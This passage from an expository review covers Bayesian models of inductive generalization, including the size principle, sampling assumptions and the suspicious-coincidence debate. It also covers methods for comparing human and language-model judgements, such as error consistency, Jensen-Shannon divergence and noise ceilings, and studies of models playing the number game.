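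In another condition, the experimenter turned the mostly yellow box upside down and shook it until three blue balls fell out. The examples and the box were the same, but the infants could see that the experimenter hadn't chosen the balls. In this condition, 76% squeezed the yellow ball, about twice the share of those who had watched the experimenter reach in.

Gweon and colleagues model this by comparing the rule that all the balls squeak with the rule that only the blue ones do. Let β be the share of blue balls in the box, n the number taken out, and α the infant's initial probability that the experimenter is choosing only squeaky balls. The likelihood of the first rule divided by that of the second is then

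L = β^n / (α + (1 − α)β^n).

With α = 1, the infant assumes strong sampling and L equals β^n. This is the size principle again, because blue balls make up a share β of all the balls. With α = 0, the infant assumes weak sampling and L is always 1, so squeaking blue balls are no evidence that yellow ones don't squeak. With α = 0.5, three blue balls make L 0.59 for the mostly blue box and 0.03 for the mostly yellow one.

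Across the eight conditions, the average number of squeezes correlated with the model's predictions at 0.97 for α = 0.5 and 0.92 for α = 1, but not for α = 0. Infants therefore do not assume weak sampling by default. They may expect people to choose selectively, or work out from the balls how the experimenter is choosing. The experiments cannot distinguish these two possibilities because their predictions are too similar.

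### The dispute over how to present the examples

Spencer, Perone and colleagues (2011) questioned whether sampling played any part in the Dalmatian results. In Xu and Tenenbaum's experiments, the three examples were in view together, which makes it easy to compare them and notice fine details they share, such as the dark green area near the stem of every green pepper. A learner who notices these details might extend the word narrowly without considering how anyone picked the examples. In everyday life, people usually come across examples of a word at different times and places.

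Spencer and colleagues repeated the task with 58 adults in three experiments. They replicated the effect when they showed all the examples on the screen together. People extended the word to 48% of the items in the everyday category after one example and to 11% after three. The effect reversed when another group saw the three examples one at a time, for a second each. That group extended the word to 31% of the items after one example and to 53% after three. A last group saw six examples one at a time, which should have made the coincidence even more suspicious. They extended the word to 52% of the items, compared with 40% after a single example, but the difference could be due to chance.

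Spencer and colleagues had also changed the order of the trials. In their one-at-a-time experiments, all the trials with several similar examples came before the trials with a single example, whereas Xu and Tenenbaum's adults had started with the single examples. In *Still Suspicious*, Lewis and Frank (2018) separated these factors in 12 online experiments with 50 people each. They varied whether the examples appeared together or one at a time, which trials came first, whether trials of the same type came in blocks, and whether the same word was used for the single example and the three examples.

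Overall, only the order of the trials reliably changed the size of the effect. When the single-example trials came first, the effect was large whether people saw the three examples together (d from 1.10 to 1.27) or one at a time (1.24 to 1.43). When the three-example trials came first, the effect vanished if the examples appeared together (−0.04 to 0.02) and tended to reverse if they appeared one at a time (−0.43 to −0.18). Lewis and Frank reproduced both sets of results and traced most of the disagreement to trial order, which had no important role in either theory.

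They attribute this to participants treating the whole session as one conversation. Someone who has already seen three green peppers with a new name treats the next green pepper as a fourth example, although the experimenter intends it as the first. The run of green peppers already seems a suspicious coincidence, so the person extends the word narrowly on the single-example trial too. This is consistent with the size principle, but the person applies it to more examples than the experimenter intended.

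This explanation has two difficulties. First, if people were adding up examples of a word, a new word for the single pepper should have made them start afresh, but it made no difference. Lewis and Frank suggest that participants paid little attention to the words, which they never had to remember. Second, the explanation accounts for the low figure after one example in Spencer and colleagues' reversed result, but not for the high figure after three. Those participants began with the three-example trials, so no earlier single-example trials could have influenced them, yet they still extended the word to 53% of the items. Lewis and Frank found a similar interaction between order and timing. They offer an account they call highly speculative, in which seeing examples one at a time makes people less certain and so more likely to fall back on the everyday category.

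Memory and comparison may therefore still play a part. A cleaner test would give one group only single examples and another group only sets of three, shown one at a time, so that nobody could carry anything over between the two. Xu and Tenenbaum did use separate groups of children and found the narrowing, so the order of trials cannot have produced it, but the children could see all the examples at once. The suspicious-coincidence effect is well established, but it is less clear how much of it comes from reasoning about sampling and how much from what people notice and remember.

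### Mixtures of strong and weak sampling

So far, the assumption has been all or nothing. Navarro, Dry and Lee (2012), in *Sampling assumptions in inductive generalization*, argue that most people assume something in between, and that this is sensible. They imagine someone learning how strong beer is by drinking two Victoria Bitters and a Tooheys New, all 4.6% alcohol, and then a Coopers Pale Ale at 4.5%. If these were four independent random draws from all the world's beers, they would be good evidence that beer generally contains between 4% and 5% alcohol. But the second Victoria Bitter adds nothing to the first, and all the beers are Australian and often served in the same places. A cautious drinker might count them as only one or two independent examples, and so would be less surprised by a Belgian Duvel at 8.5%.

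To model this caution, Navarro and colleagues give each example a probability θ of being strongly sampled and 1 − θ of being weakly sampled. If there are N possible items, the probability of an example x under a rule h that covers it is

p(x | h, θ) = (1 − θ)/N + θ/|h|,

and 0 if the rule does not cover it. Setting θ to 1 gives strong sampling, and setting it to 0 gives weak sampling. The table applies the formula to the four-rule example and shows the probability that 10 belongs to the concept.

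| θ | After 16 | After 16, 8 | After 16, 8, 2 | After 16, 8, 2, 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (weak sampling) | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.008 | 0.0015 |
| 1 (strong sampling) | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.003 | 0.0004 |

Even a θ of 0.1 makes 10 very unlikely after four examples, because there are many more even numbers than powers of two. People with very different assumptions could therefore give almost the same answers here. Their answers would differ more if the competing rules were closer in size. Suppose two equally plausible rules cover 50 and 40 of the numbers up to 100. After ten examples that fit both, a learner with θ = 1 is 90% sure of the smaller rule, while a learner with θ = 0.1 is only 61% sure.

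Navarro and colleagues estimated θ separately for each participant in two experiments, using simple tasks in which the items varied along a single dimension. Most people's answers fitted some mixture of strong and weak sampling, but the mixture varied widely, from close to strong sampling for some people to close to weak for others. It also depended on the pattern of examples they saw. The cover story about where the examples came from made no difference to people's answers. This conflicts with the companion study on who picked the examples and with that study's replications, possibly because a sentence in the instructions is much easier to overlook than picking the examples oneself or watching balls fall out of a box.

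### What counts as the human answer

These results make it hard to identify a single human baseline. After seeing one example, Xu and Tenenbaum's adults extended a new word to the everyday category 76% of the time. The figure was 48% when Spencer and colleagues repeated the experiment, and 25% and 16% in two supplementary experiments by the same team, in which the three-example trials came first. All these adults answered essentially the same question about closely matched photographs. A researcher testing whether a language model generalizes too broadly could reach opposite conclusions depending on which figure they used for comparison.

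An average can also differ from every participant's judgment. If half the participants assumed strong sampling and half assumed weak sampling, their average probability that 10 fits the rule after seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64 would be 0.25, although the first half would put it close to 0 and the second half at about 0.5. A majority vote discards even more information about how participants differ. *On Language Models' Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences* (Padmanabhan, Misra and colleagues, 2025) uses a majority vote of about 12 people for each number to represent the human answer.

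A fair comparison would tell people and models the same thing about where the examples came from, give them the same earlier trials, and compare the model's answers with the spread of individual people's answers as well as their average. It should also allow that a model may have made a different but reasonable assumption about sampling. For example, a model that gives 10 a 50% chance of fitting the rule after seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64 disagrees with nearly everyone who has played the number game. But if the user had picked those four numbers without knowing the rule and only then checked them with the program, a person who considered "even numbers" and "powers of two" equally plausible should give the same answer as the model.

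## How to measure whether a model errs where people err

Suppose a person and a language model each answer 100 questions about a hidden rule, and 80 of each one's answers agree with the intended rule. Their accuracy is the same whether they missed the same 20 questions or entirely different ones, so it doesn't show whether they misread the examples in the same way. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) therefore proposed measuring error agreement, which is how much more often two learners succeed or fail on the same items than would be expected from their accuracies alone.

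### Cohen's kappa

Two learners who are usually right will agree on many items by chance. If their accuracies are p₁ and p₂ and their errors are unrelated, the expected agreement is

c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

The first term is the chance that both are right, and the second is the chance that both are wrong. For two learners who are each 80% correct, this gives 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. Cohen's kappa, a statistic that social scientists use to check whether two raters agree, compares this figure with the observed agreement, c_obs:

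κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

If the two learners agree on 84% of the items, kappa is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5. The table shows how kappa changes with the number of errors they share.

| Questions both get wrong, out of 100 | Observed agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | −0.25 |
| 4 | 68% | 0 |
| 12 | 84% | 0.5 |
| 20 | 100% | 1 |

Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, give kappa a more intuitive meaning. They prove that if two learners are equally accurate, and one copies the other's result on some items and answers the rest independently, kappa equals the share of items copied. For example, kappa would be 0.5 if a model copied a person's successes and failures on half the questions.

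This use of kappa depends only on whether each answer is right. If a question has more than two possible answers, two learners can give different wrong answers, perhaps because they followed different unintended rules, and still be counted as agreeing. To check whether the mistakes themselves match, researchers can apply kappa to the answers instead.

Geirhos and colleagues used the measure to compare how ten people and several neural networks classified 1,280 pictures, each combining the shape of one object with the texture of another. The average kappa was 0.331 between two people but 0.068 between people and ResNet-50, a standard network. It was no higher (0.066) for CORnet-S, which its developers had called the best current model of the part of the primate brain that recognizes objects. The kappa between the two networks was 0.711, so CORnet-S failed on much the same pictures as ResNet-50.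 Accuracy alone would not have revealed this pattern, though these networks are old and don't process language.

A high kappa would not have proved that the networks recognize objects as people do. Geirhos and colleagues point out that two sorting algorithms can produce identical output by different steps.

Kappa is also hard to interpret when the model and the person differ in accuracy. Suppose a model is 95% correct and a person is 60% correct. If their errors were independent, they would be expected to agree on 59% of the items. They can't agree on more than 65%, so kappa can't exceed 0.15 even if the person fails on every item that the model gets wrong. If the model makes no mistakes, kappa is 0 whatever the person does. A low kappa for a very capable model may therefore mean only that it makes few mistakes.

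Klein and colleagues recommend using items that people get right about half the time, because kappa then equals the share of results the model copies from people, whatever its accuracy. This makes kappa easier to interpret, but the model's accuracy still limits how high kappa can be. A model that is 90% correct can reach a kappa of at most 0.2, because copying more results from people who are wrong half the time would lower its accuracy.

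Estimating kappa precisely also takes a lot of data. With 100 questions, a kappa of 0.5 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.3 to 0.7. Klein and colleagues found by simulation that the interval is still about 0.2 wide with 400 questions. They reanalysed two influential comparisons of people and vision models and confirmed the general gap between people and machines, but many of the reported differences between models were too small to distinguish from chance.

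### Comparing distributions of answers

Kappa for errors can be computed only when each question has a right answer, and questions in the number game don't have one. Researchers can instead compare the model's probability for each answer with the share of people who gave it. One common measure is the squared correlation, R², which runs from 0 to 1 and shows how closely the two sets of numbers follow a straight line.

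A perfect R² does not mean that the model's answers match people's, because the fitted line can have any slope. Suppose 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of people accept four numbers, and a model accepts the same numbers with probabilities of 2%, 4%, 6% and 8%. R² is 1, although the model would almost always reject two numbers that most people accept. Geirhos and colleagues left correlation out of their analysis for a similar reason, citing earlier work showing that it is not a suitable measure of agreement.

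A correlation between averages also doesn't measure how much people differ. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, discuss an earlier study in which GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios correlated at 0.95 with people's average ratings. In their own experiment, they asked people and GPT-4o-mini to rate someone who always pays off debts before buying things for themselves. People's ratings had a standard deviation of 1.46, compared with 0.14 for the model's.

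The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares whole distributions of answers. If P(a) is the share of people who give answer a, Q(a) is the model's probability for it, and M(a) is the average of the two, the divergence is

JSD = ½ Σ P(a) log₂[P(a)/M(a)] + ½ Σ Q(a) log₂[Q(a)/M(a)].

Each sum runs over all the possible answers. The result is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no answer in common. It measures, in bits, how much information one answer gives on average about whether it came from a person or the model, if both sources are equally likely. Some researchers report its square root, which is larger for values between 0 and 1, so the two versions are not directly comparable.

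Suppose 80% of people say that a number fits the rule and 20% say that it doesn't. A model that always says yes has a divergence of 0.11 from them, and a model that always says no has one of 0.61. A model that says yes half the time is the closest to people, with a divergence of 0.07. A comparison with the majority vote would instead rank the always-yes model first, so which model looks more human can depend on the measure.

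### The ceiling set by disagreement among people

No model can predict people perfectly if people disagree. When they split 60 to 40 on a question, the best guess about a randomly chosen person is right 60% of the time. The noise ceiling is the best score the data allow, and a model's score means little without it. The kappa between people was 0.331, so a kappa of 0.07 between people and networks was a poor result, but it would have been a good one if the kappa between people had been 0.08.

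How often people agree with each other is a useful reference point for a model's agreement with people, though a model can score somewhat higher. If a question splits people 60 to 40, two randomly chosen people agree 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). A model that always gives the majority's answer agrees with a random person 60% of the time, so it can appear more typical than an actual person.

Small samples also lower the ceiling for R². In the number game data from Bigelow and Piantadosi, each share comes from only about 11 answers. Suppose the shares in the whole population average 50%, with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. A model that predicted these shares exactly would still have an expected R² of only about 0.86 against samples of 11, because of chance variation in who took part. Researchers can estimate this ceiling by randomly splitting the participants into two groups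 and checking how well one group's answers predict the other's, then correcting for the smaller size of each group.

### What makes a comparison fair

A model can also differ from people because it was tested under different conditions. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) borrows a distinction from linguistics and developmental psychology between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does when prompted to use that knowledge. For example, babies may drop their toys because they have poor control of their hands, not because they know nothing about gravity. When psychologists show them an object that seems to float, they stare at it for longer, as if surprised.

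Taking such constraints into account can also confirm a difference. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers don't learn to speak, but this could be because of their vocal tracts. Researchers therefore taught American Sign Language to a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar, which made a difference in competence more likely.

Language models need the same care with instructions and practice. In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) describe a study in which people did better than models at matching subjects with verbs in sentences with several nested clauses. The people had received instructions, training and feedback, but the models had no preparation. When another researcher put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

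Results also depend on how the model is tested. Researchers can ask a model which of two sentences is better, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied", or they can check which one the model gives a higher probability. Millière and Rathkopf report that the second method often gives better results, because asking also tests whether the model can make explicit judgements about grammar. In the number game, a model could also answer differently when asked to list the numbers that fit than when asked about each number separately.

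Incentives are harder to match, because people may put in more effort when they are paid or competing, and payment has no obvious equivalent for a model. The closest match may be to tell both to be as accurate as possible and give both enough time, which for a model means letting it write out enough reasoning before it answers. Millière and Rathkopf compare a model that has to answer at once with a student who fails a problem in their head but solves it with pen and paper.

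A fair comparison sometimes requires different conditions for people and machines. Firestone notes that psychologists reward rats with water and adults with money, because the same reward would not motivate both. In other cases, a fair comparison requires placing the machine's restrictions on people. Some image networks, which have to choose from a fixed list of labels, identify patterns that look meaningless to people as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from a few of the same labels, people picked the network's answer more often than chance would predict.

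When a model and people respond differently to an ambiguous task, the difference may reflect the model's preference rather than a lack of competence. Firestone describes networks that classified a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant. Similar networks classified by shape after training on pictures in which texture was no help, so they could learn to use shape, but their earlier training had not required it. Someone who writes two examples in a prompt mostly needs to know which rule a model follows by default. An ordinary prompt is the right test for that, even if a more elaborate one would be a fairer test of what the model can do.

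### Test items that a model has seen before

Psychologists often publish their materials and results, and these can end up in a model's training data. Bigelow and Piantadosi's dataset, for example, has been freely available since 2016. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) tested 21 current models on four well-known psychological questionnaires and reports that they could recall the questions accurately, apply the scoring and adjust their answers to reach a target score.

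Such contamination can distort a comparison in either direction. A model trained on people's typical answers may reproduce them without sharing the preferences behind them. It may also solve a famous puzzle that most people get wrong because the solution was in its training data, and so look less human than it would on a new puzzle of the same kind.

Researchers can check whether a model has memorized an experiment's text. *Centaur* (2024) post-trained a language model, also called Centaur, on Psych-101, a collection of about ten million human responses from 160 experiments. It also tested how quickly the predictions of the model before post-training became nearly certain as it read each experiment's text, since rapid certainty suggests that a model has seen the text before. The test found no sign of memorization, but it covered only the text before the participant's first choice. It also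 can't detect whether a model has read about an experiment's findings in different wording.

New items are a stronger safeguard. Schröder and colleagues took 30 published moral scenarios and changed a few words or letters to alter the meaning greatly. In one, a person cuts off an elder's beard "to shame him". People rated this −2.94 on average, with negative numbers meaning immoral. When the ending became "to shave him", the average rose to 0.48, but GPT-4o-mini's rating hardly moved, from −3.90 to −3.82. A newer model may well notice the change, but the test is still useful for any model, because agreement on published items alone can't show whether a model responds to the meaning as people do. In the number game, a researcher could use sets of examples that no published study has used.

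### Many samples from one model are not many people

Researchers often put the same question to a model many times and treat the answers as if they came from a group of participants. Brousse and Radpour (2026), in *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models*, show what can go wrong. They gave 108 people sentences about what someone can do, such as bake a cake, with the word "even" or "only" added, and asked them to rate the ability of the person described from 1 to 5. They also put each of the 60 sentences to Llama 3.3 70B 20 times in each of four layouts of the scale.

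People and the model both rated sentences with "only" higher than sentences with "even". People's average ratings were 4.31 for "only" and 2.07 for "even", and the model's were 5.00 and 1.41. But the model gave every sentence with "only" the maximum rating on every run, 2,400 times in all. In a follow-up test on some of the sentences, its answers stayed highly stable at every setting of temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Changing the temperature had little effect because the model put almost all the probability on one answer.

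Brousse and Radpour conclude that variation between runs of one model is noise around a single judgement, while variation between people reflects real differences in how they interpret a sentence. More runs give a more precise estimate of that model's judgement, but they don't show how other models would answer.

Even a model whose answers vary can match a group of people on each question without answering like any person in the group. Suppose that after some examples, 60% of people settle on powers of two and 40% on even numbers. The first group will reject 10, 12 and 14, and the second will accept all three. A model that accepts each of these numbers 40% of the time, independently of the others, matches the share of people who accept each number, but in most sessions it accepts some and rejects others, which none of these people would do. To detect this, researchers have to compare complete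 sets of answers from individual sessions as well as the share for each question.

### Post-training makes models less like people

In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) tested predictions of individual answers on a much larger scale. Their dataset, Psych-201, contains 25.9 million responses from 208,021 people in hundreds of experiments, including tests of reasoning, memory, language and risky choice. Each entry is a transcript of one person's whole session, including the instructions, questions and answers, so a model can use the person's earlier answers to predict the next one.

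The measure is the average negative log-likelihood, −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the person's actual response. With natural logarithms, a response that the model gave a probability of 80% adds 0.22, and one that it gave 1% adds 4.6. Lower scores are better, and confident but wrong predictions of what people will do raise the score sharply. Unlike R², this measure always reflects the error when every probability is too low, and it can be used without a right answer.

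In three families of models, Qwen, Llama and Olmo, base models predicted people better than their post-trained versions in almost every direct comparison. The average effect was 0.11 standard deviations (Cohen's d) for training to follow instructions, 0.14 for training to reason and 0.07 for training to process images. These effects are small, since two bell curves overlap by about 94% at a d of 0.14. The effect was largest in experiments on reasoning and language.

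Binz and colleagues found that a post-trained model's most probable answer matches people's answers less often than the base model's does. Greater certainty therefore can't be the whole explanation for why post-trained models predict people's behaviour less well. If post-training only made models too certain to capture the randomness in people's behaviour, their most probable answers should still match people's at least as often as the base model's do. The main results use plain-text prompts. To check whether this put post-trained models at a disadvantage, Binz and colleagues also tried the chat format that the developers intended, and these models did even worse.

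Newer base models in the Qwen family predicted people better than older ones, but the versions trained to follow instructions fell further behind their base models. The gap was 0.02 in Qwen2, 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. This trend comes from one family, so other developers' models may not follow it. Further training can also make a model more human-like. Centaur, which its developers trained on human choices, predicted people 0.28 standard deviations better than its base model on tasks outside its training data.

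### Does reasoning make models more or less human-like?

*Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) reaches a seemingly opposite conclusion. In its game, one of four buttons shows red 90% of the time, and the other three show red half the time. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, with up to three buttons blocked in each round, and then says which one is biased. Forty-six people each completed 100 games, and language models played a text version.

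People found the biased button in about 61% of games, roughly the same as the best model, GPT-5 mini. Models did better when they reasoned at length, mainly because they drew better conclusions from the evidence. They improved only a little at choosing which buttons to press, and the best quarter of people remained clearly ahead at this. Guiomar and colleagues fitted a mathematical model to each player's choices, with settings for how well the player retained earlier evidence and how reliably they chose the button it favoured. Longer reasoning moved the language models' settings closer to those of people, especially skilled players.

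The two findings are compatible because the studies compared different things. Binz and colleagues compared base models with post-trained ones, and scored the probability of each person's next response without letting the model reason first. Guiomar and colleagues mostly compared the same post-trained models with more and less reasoning. They measured similarity by the fitted settings, and two players with the same settings can still fail in different games. Skilled people also do well at their task, so a model that made fewer mistakes would tend to become more like those people.

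Reasoning should have the opposite effect on tasks where most people make the same mistake, because a model that reasons its way to the right answer will match people less closely. Binz and colleagues offer a similar explanation for the large gap in reasoning experiments. They suggest that post-training, which rewards correct answers, may remove human biases that the base model had learned. A direct test would measure how well the models in the button game predict each person's choices, with and without reasoning, and repeat this on a task that most people get wrong.

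Whether language models err where people do therefore depends on the version tested, so a study should report whether it used a base or post-trained model, how much reasoning it allowed and how it formatted the prompt. The same applies to studies that compare how people and models rate written rules, or how fast they learn. Base models are better for finding out whether human preferences among rules can be learned from text alone. To find out how a chatbot will interpret two examples, researchers need to test that chatbot with the reasoning setting its users have.

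## Language models in the number game

The number game suits language models because it needs only a line of text and a yes-or-no question. Two studies from 2025 gave models the example sets from the large dataset of Bigelow and Piantadosi (2016) and compared the answers with people's. One reported that its models accepted far too many numbers, while the other reported that its model, after a single example, accepted almost nothing except that example. The models tested are now old, but the reasons for the disagreement matter for any later test.

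### Asking the question plainly

Padmanabhan and colleagues tested five post-trained models: OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, and the small open models Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. In their plain prompt, they described a computer program that produces whole numbers up to 100, gave examples such as 64 and 96, and asked whether the program would also produce 49.

They wanted to know whether a model's answers follow the smallest fitting rule, and whether they follow it more closely as examples accumulate. To measure this, they compared the set Y of numbers that a model accepts with the set h that a rule covers, using the F1 score:

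F1 = 2|Y ∩ h| / (|Y| + |h|).

Here |Y ∩ h| counts the numbers that Y and h share. The score is 1 if the two sets are identical and 0 if they share none. The table shows the scores for three ways of answering after the examples 16, 8, 2 and 64.

| Numbers the model accepts | F1 with powers of two | F1 with even numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Only the four examples | 0.73 | 0.15 |
| All seven powers of two | 1.00 | 0.21 |
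| Every number from 1 to 100 | 0.13 | 0.67 |

A model that accepts every number appears to have inferred the broadest rule, while one that only repeats the examples appears to have inferred the narrowest, although it has not generalized at all. Its F1 score against the powers of two would rise from 0.25 after one example to 0.73 after four, only because it has more examples to repeat. The F1 score is therefore informative only alongside the share of numbers that the model accepts.

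With the plain prompt, most models matched the smallest rule no better than answering randomly or always answering yes would, and more examples mostly made no difference. GPT-4o improved slightly with three or four examples. People's majority vote moved strongly towards the smallest rule as the number of examples increased, though less strongly than the Bayesian model did.

The models also differed widely in how often they answered yes. The next table shows how often each model did so across all questions about numbers, with the plain prompt and two others. A majority of people answered yes to 24% of the same questions, and the Bayesian model answered yes to 12%.

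| Model | Plain prompt | Two worked examples | Listed properties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 85% | 59% | 23% |
| Mistral-7B | 52% | 78% | 79% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 42% | 12% | 68% |
| GPT-4o | 34% | 11% | 25% |
| GPT-3.5 | 4% | 38% | 7% |

For numbers, only Llama-3-8B and, barely, Mistral-7B mostly answered yes to the plain prompt, although Padmanabhan and colleagues describe the models in general as doing so. GPT-3.5 almost always answered no.

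Models that identified number properties more accurately were not more sensitive to suspicious coincidences. The researchers tested whether poor arithmetic explained the weak results, since a model that can't recognize a power of two can't give that rule more weight. They asked questions such as whether 2 is an even number, and the average F1 ranged from 0.38 for Mistral-7B to 0.98 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o identified nearly all the properties but made little use of them when it answered the plain question.

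### Listing the properties of each number

A different prompt listed those properties for 64, 96 and 49 before asking about the numbers. For 64, the list included being even, a perfect square and a power of two. With these lists, GPT-4o came close to people both in how often the smallest rule matched its answers best and in how well that rule matched them. It also said yes about as often as people did, so it was not just repeating the examples.

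The examples 93, 43, 83 and 53 are all odd and all end in 3. Under the size principle, these four examples favour "ends in 3" over "odd" by (50/10)^4, or 625 to 1. People strongly preferred "ends in 3". GPT-4o did too with the lists, but not without them.

The lists might have made the task too easy. A model could accept only numbers that have every property the examples share, without accounting for how unlikely the examples would be under a broader rule. That shortcut would favour small rules from the first example. But GPT-4o's preference for small rules grew with the number of examples, as people's did, so the shortcut probably doesn't fully explain that preference.

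The other models gained less. With the lists, Llama-3-8B answered yes about as often as people did, but often to different numbers. GPT-3.5 favoured the smallest rule, but it answered yes to only 7% of the questions, and the scoring gives too much credit for that pattern. Gemma-2-9B showed no clear pattern.

The third prompt gave two worked examples with reasons, such as accepting 24 after 36, 21, 75 and 84 because all are divisible by 3. This is a form of chain-of-thought prompting, which encourages a model to reason before it answers. It helped GPT-4o almost as much as the lists did, but it often didn't help the smaller models with numbers.

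Padmanabhan and colleagues also made a version of the game with 500 well-known cities and 18 rules, such as "in Europe" or "a capital". Frankfurt and Marseille, for example, are both in Europe, in the northern hemisphere and in developed countries. The models were much more accurate on these facts than on the properties of numbers, with an average F1 of at least 0.81. They still showed no preference for the smallest rule when given the plain question. Listing the facts helped Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B more than it had with numbers, and it cut GPT-4o's share of yes answers from 85% to 30%, close to the Bayesian model's 23%. Nobody collected people's answers for the cities, so this version shows whether models follow the size principle but not whether they answer as people do.

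People played the number game without a list of properties. GPT-4o's result with the lists therefore shows that it could weigh rules much as people do when given the rules. Its answers to the question without a list better indicate what a user would have got by giving it two or three examples.

### Letting a model propose the rules

*Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (Ellis, 2023) had earlier divided the work the other way round. It used Codex, an OpenAI language model trained on program code, to generate the rules and Bayes' rule to weigh them.

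Codex generated up to 100 possible rules in English from the examples, such as "a power of 2", then translated each into a short program. Running each program on the numbers from 1 to 100 showed which ones fit the rule. Ellis weighted the rules by combining a prior with a likelihood that follows the size principle, apart from a small allowance for stray examples. Hypothesis averaging over these rules then gave the prediction for a new number.

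Each rule's prior depended on its wording. Another small language model turned the wording into 384 numbers, and Ellis weighted these to fit the predictions to the average ratings of the eight participants in Tenenbaum's original experiment. With 100 proposed rules, the predictions reached an R² of 0.95 on ratings that Ellis had left out of the fitting. Ellis also asked GPT-4 directly whether each number belonged, but even after he rescaled its probabilities to fit people's ratings, its judgements were "decidedly different from humans".

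Ellis's 0.95 is impressive but rests on little data. Tenenbaum's experiment produced at most 240 average ratings, 30 for each of eight sets of examples, and Ellis's model has about 400 adjustable parameters. Ellis held out individual ratings rather than whole sets, so the model had already been trained on people's answers to other questions about the same examples. Tenenbaum's model, with two adjustable parameters, had reached 0.91.

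The variations are more instructive than the overall fit. The predictions were poor when the language model proposed rules without seeing the examples, because there are too many possible rules to guess at random. The predictions also became much worse when the rules were written as programs from the start instead of in English. This fits Goodman's idea that habits of description shape which patterns people extend, since ordinary English wording carried useful information about which rules people find natural.

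Codex could suggest sensible rules, and GPT-4o could choose sensibly among properties that someone else had listed. Direct yes-or-no questions required a model to do both at once, and the answers from models of that period were much less like people's.

### A model that stayed with the example

In *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, Bazigaran and Sohn (2025) mainly tested o1-mini, an early OpenAI reasoning model. They gave it all 255 example sets, asked about every number from 1 to 100, and averaged its yes-or-no answers over ten runs.

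When the only example was 15, 10 or 43, o1-mini accepted that number and hardly any others. People accepted a mixture of nearby numbers and numbers that fit a rule, such as multiples of 5. Given 70 and 15, both people and o1-mini found a rule that covered the two. Given 10 and 3, people accepted numbers less often the farther they were from the examples, but o1-mini showed no such gradual decline. Once there were four examples, o1-mini's answers matched the Bayesian model about as closely as people's did.

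To find out where the difference came from, Bazigaran and Sohn compared both sets of answers with several versions of the Bayesian model. The table gives the average Jensen-Shannon divergence, where lower values mean a closer match. The standard errors are 0.01 or 0.02.

| Version of the Bayesian model | People | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Full model, baseline settings | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| Full model, settings fitted to the answers | 0.30 | 0.49 |
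| Only the rule with the highest posterior | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| No size principle | 0.33 | 0.65 |
| Only the rule with the highest likelihood | 0.66 | 0.42 |

The version that uses only the rule with the highest likelihood matched o1-mini best and people worst. It has no prior, so it always picks the smallest rule that fits. The hypothesis space includes intervals one number long, so after the single example 15, it picks the interval containing only 15, which has the maximum likelihood of 1. After 70 and 15, the shortest interval that fits covers 56 numbers and the multiples of 5 cover only 20, so it picks the multiples of 5. It therefore doesn't generalize from a single example but does from two that are far apart, much as o1-mini did.

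The fitted settings seem to give a different picture. The best value for the rule bias, the share of the prior that goes to mathematical rules instead of intervals, was 1.0 for o1-mini and 0.9 for people. The gap is small, but a bias of 1.0 gives intervals a prior of zero, so no examples could produce a gradient. It also excludes the one-number interval that explains o1-mini's answers to single examples in the highest-likelihood version. The two descriptions cannot both be literally true of o1-mini. Each captures part of its behaviour, but even the better one, at 0.42, fits o1-mini less well than the fitted full model fits people.

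The yes-or-no format may also have exaggerated o1-mini's caution. In the earlier example with four rules, the numbers 10, 20 and 9 each have a probability below one half after the single example 16. A model that always gives the likelier answer would reject them on every run, even if it assigned them a substantial probability. People differ from one another, so a few accept such numbers and the average falls between yes and no. The format cannot fully explain o1-mini's caution, because a model answering this way would still accept 4, 32 and 64. Ratings on a scale would show how much of o1-mini's apparent failure to generalize was uncertainty.

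### Does the size principle still describe people?

The version without the size principle matched people slightly better than the baseline did (0.33 against 0.36). This looks like evidence against the size principle. In Tenenbaum's experiment, by contrast, removing the principle made the fit clearly worse.

The model settings make this comparison weaker evidence against the size principle. The baseline has a rule bias of 0.5, and Bazigaran and Sohn label the reduced versions as having fixed parameters. They adjusted the full model to people's answers, which lowered its divergence to 0.30, but they did not report the same adjustment for the version without the size principle, so it is unclear which would fit better if both were adjusted. The adjusted model also treats 15% of people's behaviour as noise. In the likelihood, this weakens the size principle in much the same way as Navarro and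 colleagues' mixture of strong and weak sampling. The result is a reason to doubt that people apply the principle at full strength, a doubt that other experiments had already raised.

Lake, Jagadish and Jiang (2026), in *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models*, show more clearly where the Bayesian model goes wrong. They trained a neural network to imitate it, then trained the network further on people's answers to 178 of the example sets. On 51 sets not used in training, the network's predictions correlated at 0.81 with the share of people who said yes, compared with 0.66 for the original Bayesian model.

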